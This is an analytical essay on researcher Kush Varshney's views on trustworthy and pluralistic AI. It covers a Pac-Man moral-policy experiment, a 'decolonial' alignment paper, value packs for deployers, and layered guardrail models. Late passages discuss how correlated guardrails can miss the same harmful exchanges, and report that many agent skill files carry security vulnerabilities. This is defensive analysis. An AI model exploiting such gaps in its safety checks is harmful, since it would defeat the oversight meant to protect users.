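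But courts in the study also imposed larger sums on poor defendants than on richer ones, so the people with small debts may have been better able to pay. Only a pilot can separate the two explanations. PARCA is not a neutral source either, since it employs Leah Nelson, who co-led the MDRC project and co-wrote the IBM paper.

The Trump administration cancelled a $2.5 million grant to extend the project to four other states, as WBHM's *Court fees can pile up* (2025) reported. In August 2026, a state commission recommended that Alabama simplify and standardise its court fees, according to News From The States' *Alabama commission recommends simplifying, standardizing court fees* (2026). IBM's analysis helped start the research in Jefferson County, but it is too early to credit the analysis with lowering debts.

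### A summer's work in minutes

On both podcasts, Varshney also described a project with the International Center for Advocates Against Discrimination. The organization wanted to label sentences in human rights documents according to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger. IBM researchers built a language tool for this in about 2018. In January 2023, Varshney and someone from the organization did the same task with ChatGPT.

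Varshney's two versions differ in minor details. On ACM ByteCast, he said the original tool took "a whole summer" and the ChatGPT session two minutes. On Humans of AI, he said the tool took a couple of months and the session five minutes, and added that she had done it herself while he sat beside her. More importantly, he gave no accuracy figures in either version, although he said on Humans of AI that ChatGPT did "exactly the same thing".

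A fair comparison would test each system on several hundred expert-labelled sentences and count its errors, including on rare goals. A few minutes is enough to see that the answers look sensible, but not to find out whether the model misses one relevant sentence in five. The original comparison also leaves out work that the organization didn't have to repeat in 2023, because it had already decided in the first project which labels it wanted and what a good answer looked like.

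The story does show that somebody without programming skills could get useful-looking labels almost immediately. Varshney concluded that many analyses would no longer need a professional data scientist. That was a reasonable forecast for labelling text, and models have improved enormously since. It fits the Jefferson County project less well, because the team needed the judges' cooperation, which a chatbot can't secure. The team also had to decode files from an old government system, which a chatbot can now help with, and decide what to count as a high debt.

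The story also fits poorly with his advice against shortcuts. An organization that can get an answer in two minutes has less reason to spend weeks deciding whether it asked the right question.

### Designing for people with few resources

Kifle asked Varshney why companies would build technology for people with little money. He answered with "bottom of the pyramid" innovation, the idea that companies should design for the world's poorest people, who are also the largest group of potential customers. *New Market Creation via Innovation* (2017) credits the idea to the management scholar C. K. Prahalad. Designers begin by asking users what they need, then make something cheap, robust and easy to use. Varshney argued that the result is often better and cheaper for rich customers too, which gives companies a reason to start with the poor.

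His main example was Aravind Eye Hospital in India, which performs cataract surgery at very large scale. He said that its results were 10 times better than in the United States and its operations 1,000 times cheaper "or something like that". The second figure can't be right, because an American operation costs a few thousand dollars and Aravind's would have to cost a few dollars. Estimates are usually in the tens of dollars, which makes Aravind perhaps a hundred times cheaper. He didn't say what he meant by results, and a tenfold advantage would need evidence from comparable patients. Aravind is still an impressive example of cheap, good care, but it also depends on paying patients to subsidise free operations, which is a different incentive from the one Varshney described.

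Aneel Karnani, a colleague of Prahalad's at the University of Michigan, made the main objection to the theory in 2007. He argued that the market is much smaller than Prahalad had claimed, because very poor people spend most of their money on food and other necessities. In his view, companies would do more good by employing poor people and buying from them than by selling to them. Cheap products have also had mixed results. *New Market Creation via Innovation* presents the Tata Nano, a car priced at about $2,200, as a landmark of this kind of innovation, but Tata had almost stopped making it by the end of 2018 because too few people bought it.

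Technology projects for poor communities face a similar problem. *The Elusive Model of Technology, Media, Social Development, and Financial Sustainability* (2019) describes a team that runs voice services over ordinary phones. The team had not approached commercial investors because it believed they had no interest in poor users. Charities would pay for new ideas but expected markets or governments to expand them later, even though people had often needed those ideas because markets and governments had failed.

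Varshney thought that chatbots already met many of Prahalad's requirements, since anyone could use them and millions of users shared the cost. The main gap he saw in 2023 was that they worked poorly with spreadsheets and the other simple tools that small organizations rely on, and that gap has since narrowed a great deal. But ChatGPT is an odd example for his argument, because OpenAI built a general product with money from wealthy investors rather than asking poor people what they needed. People with fewer resources benefited later, and those who spoke a language with little written material online benefited least. Designers who had started with those users would have noticed that sort of need first.

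## Whose values a language model should follow

In his 2018 Carnegie Council talk, Varshney said engineers should put society's values into the loss function, the formula for how bad each error is. He admitted that choosing the right formula was hard because somebody first has to find out what society values. He added that the formula could change with the situation.

Varshney spoke as if a society had one set of values. Five years later, when a few companies were training chatbots for the whole world, he argued for value pluralism, the view that several value systems can be equally valid. On this view, a model should follow the values that suit the place where people use it. This addresses a real problem with chatbots, but it doesn't settle whose values a model should follow when people in the same place disagree.

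### Pac-Man and the ghosts

People can often demonstrate values that they can't write down as a formula. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and seven colleagues, including Varshney, tested whether a software agent could learn a moral rule from demonstrations.

The team used the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze as the player eats dots. After eating a special capsule, the player can briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. The team chose "don't eat ghosts" as the moral rule. The rule protects nobody, since an eaten ghost returns to the middle of the maze, but a player who obeys it gives up the extra points.

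The agent learned two policies, or rules for choosing its next move. It learned the first by playing the game and finding which moves earned the most points. It gained 10 points for a dot, 200 for a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 for getting caught and 1 for each step. This policy averaged 1,676 points.

The second policy came from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The team assumed that the demonstrator's rewards had the form

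reward = w₁(dots eaten) + w₂(maze cleared) + w₃(ghosts eaten) + w₄(caught)

and the algorithm estimated the four weights from 100 demonstration games. The weight on ghosts came out strongly negative, equivalent to a penalty of about 930 points per ghost on the game's own scale. An agent trained on these rewards ate almost no ghosts (0.03 per game) and averaged 1,269 points.

An orchestrator then chose between the two policies at every step. It was a contextual bandit, a method named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler learns which machine pays best by trying them, and a contextual bandit also learns how the answer depends on the situation. Here the two machines were the policies, and the situation was Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost. After each move, the orchestrator received the payoff

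λ × (moral reward now and later) + (1 − λ) × (game points now and later)

The user sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, to decide how much the moral rule counts.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly as λ rose. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains the threshold. Eating a ghost gains 200 points but loses about 930 in moral reward so, ignoring later consequences, it is worthwhile when 200(1 − λ) is greater than 930λ, or when λ is below about 0.18. At moderate values above the threshold, the orchestrator used the moral policy whenever any ghost was scared and played for points the rest of the time.

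The team could have added the moral penalty to the points and trained a single policy, which would have been closer to what Varshney proposed in the talk. They kept two policies so that a person could see which one was in control at each moment.

Varshney described the experiment differently on ACM ByteCast in 2023. He said the agent had learned from people playing, and the moral policy took over in dilemmas, such as when a ghost cornered Pac-Man near a capsule. He dated the demo to 2019, so he may have had a later version in mind. In the 2018 experiment, software produced the demonstrations used for training. The team trained a player with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error.

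The algorithm therefore recovered a rule that programmers had already written as a number, in a game where "ghosts eaten" was one of only four things it could take into account. That is weak evidence that it could learn a value nobody had thought to list. The experiment also hardly tested Varshney's reason for having a second policy, which was that the agent should use its own creativity to play well. The maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370, so the orchestrator could add only about 100 points to the moral policy's own score.

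*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) puts "ethical values" in quotation marks when it describes the method. That caution seems right, because a user who sets λ to 0.2 gets an agent that has learned the rule but still breaks it.

### A few companies' values

Varshney told the Pac-Man story in answer to Kifle's question about how to bring different moral views into AI. He also cited the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, which found three clusters of countries with somewhat different answers. He said the safety rules of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard each reflected what "the engineers in that company" thought was bad. He wanted models to accept "policy packs" from many sources, including laws, company policies and indigenous knowledge, and to deal with conflicts between them.

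Varshney (2023) made the full argument in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, a paper first posted that September. He likens companies with closed models to metropoles, the powers that ruled colonies. Colonial rulers presented their own moral philosophy as neutral and rational, and the philosophies of the people they ruled as irrational. He thinks AI companies are repeating this in three ways. They sell access to a model without letting customers change its values. They start from Western moral philosophy, which mostly looks for principles that hold for everyone. And they express values as explicit instructions, which leaves out traditions that teach morality through stories, ritual or dance.

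Varshney's main example is the set of aims "helpful, harmless and honest". Few people would oppose them, but he asks to whom the model should be helpful or harmless. A chatbot that drafts an eviction letter helps the landlord and harms the tenant, and the aim of being helpful doesn't determine whose interests should come first.

Varshney's remedy is an open model that communities can adapt cheaply. He recommends low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is one of the tables of numbers that make up the model, LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

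W′ = W + BA

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers together, about 0.4% as many, so training them takes far fewer resources. Communities would publish their adaptations in a shared library, and an orchestrator like the one in Pac-Man would choose which to apply to each request. Varshney noted that researchers had not yet demonstrated such an orchestrator with language models.

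As an example of low-cost adaptation, Varshney cites Jacaranda Health, a maternal health organization in East Africa that trained Meta's open model Llama 2 further on Swahili text, then taught it to answer questions about health and farming. This shows that a small organization can adapt an open model, but the training mainly added language and local knowledge, which people disagree about much less than they do about values.

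The colonial comparison works best as an argument about power. A few companies choose the default behaviour of systems that people use everywhere, and calling the defaults neutral makes them harder to question. But a customer can change suppliers, which a colony could not do. The argument also suits Varshney's employer, IBM. He discloses in the paper that IBM belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models. On Humans of AI, he said his view came partly from IBM's business, because its customers work in many countries and industries, each with its own rules. He also mentioned his time in Africa and his family's origins in India, where some of his ancestors had worked for independence.

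### General and particular duties

Varshney explained his alternative on the podcast with dharma, which in Indian traditions means what is right. Sādhāraṇa dharma covers general duties that most people accept, such as not lying or stealing. Viśeṣa dharma covers duties that depend on someone's position, community and circumstances. His example was the prince in the *Bhagavad Gita* who must decide whether to fight a war against his relatives. Killing them would normally be wrong, but it may be right for him. In the paper, he also gives the example of a doctor who lies to a patient to spare them a shock.

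He said that IBM's customers generally want to avoid invented facts, hate speech and leaks of private information, but also have requirements of their own. A grocery chain wanted its chatbot never to mention poisonous foods, and a bank didn't want its chatbot to refer to other banks or their products. IBM wanted the models it used internally to follow its business conduct guidelines.

These are all reasonable engineering requirements, but they differ morally. The grocery chain is applying the general duty not to hurt people to a business that sells food. The bank is protecting itself, and a customer who asks about savings accounts might be better off hearing about a competitor's. Calling both rules viśeṣa dharma makes a commercial preference sound like a duty. Still, customers don't expect a bank clerk to recommend a rival, so the bank's rule is acceptable if its chatbot makes clear whom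 it works for and never claims that no better account exists.

Varshney's other example was a Chinese law requiring generated content to espouse "core socialist values". He called this "great for language models deployed in China", though perhaps not needed elsewhere. He was listing requirements that vary from place to place, so he may have meant only that a model sold in China has to comply.

If Varshney meant the remark as a moral claim, it would conflict with his paper, where he argues that values should come from the communities where people use a model and lists censorship among the ways the powerful use AI against others. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, also forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. Uyghur and Tibetan users have little say in what counts as either. By the paper's reasoning, the Chinese government is acting as a metropole towards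 them.

The two kinds of dharma don't resolve this, because in Varshney's examples the particular duty overrides the general one. The soldier kills despite the duty not to harm, and the doctor lies despite the duty to tell the truth. If a government can claim a similar exception, general duties give users no protection. The scheme needs a list of duties that no deployer may override, and the paper doesn't provide one.

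One possible rule would let a deployer narrow what a model does but not use it to deceive the person it is talking to. The bank's chatbot could then decline to discuss competitors but could not lie about fees. A model in China could openly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 but could not deny that they happened. This is still a low standard, since even an open refusal leaves people worse off if they can't find the information anywhere else.

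One objection Varshney answers in the paper is that a model without universal values may have no sense of right and wrong, or may be dangerous because it has too few controls. He cites an argument that open models add negligible risk, and says that dismantling such "paternalistic" objections is part of decolonization. The first reply depends on what models could do in 2023, and they have become far more capable since. The second doesn't address the danger, and people who use a model for harassment may well target members of the communities he wants to empower.

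He also considers the objection that Hindu society has oppressed women and Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. He replies that Hinduism can be separated from caste and gender hierarchy, and he rejects Hindu nationalists' use of decolonial arguments against Muslims. That may be a good defence of the religion, but the objection also applies to his method. Caste assigns people different duties according to their station, which is very close to how he defines viśeṣa dharma. Whoever decides which local values belong in the shared library needs a standard that doesn't come from those values.

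Varshney quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel on the danger of imposing a single moral doctrine. Gabriel looks for principles to guide AI that people with different moral views could all accept as fair.

In October 2026, OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The models are meant to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. This leaves room for much of the variety Varshney wants, but one company still sets the boundaries for everyone.

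### What he would add to the book

Varshney said on Humans of AI that if he revised *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, he would change little but add more about foundation models. He had just taught a day-long course on the book in Dublin and spent the last hour on this material, including how training now comes before problem specification. After adapting and auditing the model, a team adds guardrails and builds it into an application.

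He also covered risks that rarely arise when a model only returns a score. The best known is hallucination, in which he included a lack of faithfulness and a lack of factuality. If a chatbot summarizing a drug leaflet adds a side effect that the leaflet doesn't mention, the summary is unfaithful, even if the drug has that effect. If it repeats a mistake in the leaflet, the summary is faithful but false. A reader can check faithfulness against the leaflet alone, but has to know about the drug to check factuality.

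A related problem is that a team may not know whether a statement came from the user's prompt, the data used to adapt the model or the original training data, and without knowing, it will struggle to correct the statement. Varshney also worried about bullying, gaslighting and hate speech by chatbots. He told Kifle that researchers were still working out how to define hallucination and needed psychology to understand abusive behaviour.

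His last addition was a trade-off between safety and creativity. He said that if safety is a constraint, one can show mathematically that it limits creativity. In the simplest version, A is everything a model could produce, S is the safe part of A, and c(x) is how creative output x is. Then

max over S of c(x) ≤ max over A of c(x)

because every safe output is also in A. But the two sides are equal whenever the most creative output is safe. The inequality shows that a safety constraint cannot raise the maximum, but it doesn't show that the constraint costs anything in practice.

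Varshney concluded that poetry and children's bedtime stories need creativity more than safety, while contracts need safety more than creativity. Bedtime stories are an odd example because, although they don't have to be true, parents care a good deal about cruelty and violence in them. Factual accuracy and protection from upsetting content are different kinds of safety, so one setting for both would suit neither a bedtime story nor a crime novel.

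### Guardrails and agents

A guardrail model checks another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney wrote that communities couldn't customize these checks to their own values. By 2025 he was recommending guardrail models, and IBM had its own, Granite Guardian.

In *LlamaCon, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R2 rumors and JP Morgan's open letter on AI* (2025), an episode of IBM's *Mixture of Experts*, Varshney discussed several protective models that Meta had just released. One was small enough to check a request almost instantly, which he thought would make a huge difference. He said it was "just good practice" to have several layers of security, on the inputs, on the outputs and in an overall firewall. He also said that Granite Guardian led GuardBench, a benchmark for guardrail models, though his team hadn't yet evaluated Meta's new ones. A high score on common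 harms would not show how well a model enforces the grocery chain's rule about poisonous food.

The benefit of layers depends on how different they are. Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they learned from similar examples, they will tend to miss the same exchanges, and together they could still miss close to 10%. Their false alarms also add up, so if each blocks 2% of harmless exchanges, together they may block almost 4%. A nurse with an ordinary question about overdoses is more likely than most people to be blocked.

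Later in the episode, Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, suggested that good AI agents could fight bad ones. Varshney thought he had a point, and said that control doesn't always need a single governor. He compared it to the immune system, in which many defenders respond to a disease. The comparison is a good argument for varied defences, but a guardrail protects whatever its owner chooses, unlike an immune system, which protects its own body. Another panellist, Shobhit Varshney, described how much effort it takes a company to stop the AI tools of 10 or more suppliers from mentioning its competitors. Such a guardrail would serve the company but might leave its customers worse off.

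By 2026 the show was often about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Many agents rely on skills, which are files of instructions for a task. In February, Varshney was on the panel for IBM's *India's USD $200B AI hub & Claude builds C compiler*, which covered a finding that 36% of agent skills contain security vulnerabilities. In May he joined IBM's *AI skills security, Open AI Deployment Company & zero days* (2026), which covered IBM Research's response, the Mellea Skills Compiler. IBM's summaries of the two episodes list these topics but don't attribute any opinion on them to Varshney.

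According to IBM Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the compiler turns a skill written in ordinary language into a Python program with guardrails and a record that people can audit. It uses Granite Guardian to detect risks while the program runs. Suppose a skill tells an agent to refund small purchases when the customer seems honest. A program can compare each purchase with a limit and record every refund, but somebody has to choose the limit and decide what counts as seeming honest. Writing these choices into code makes them easier to inspect, but it also requires the explicit instructions that Varshney's paper had criticized as too narrow a way to express values.

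On 20 November, the panel on IBM's *Mixture of Experts* (2026) discussed ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents make purchases for their users. The host had let Claude buy an $850 projector, but Varshney, according to the episode description, wasn't quite ready to let an agent spend his money. The description doesn't give his reasons, but his bank example suggests a good one. A shopping agent told not to mention competitors, as the bank's chatbot was, would spend the customer's money as well as withhold information.
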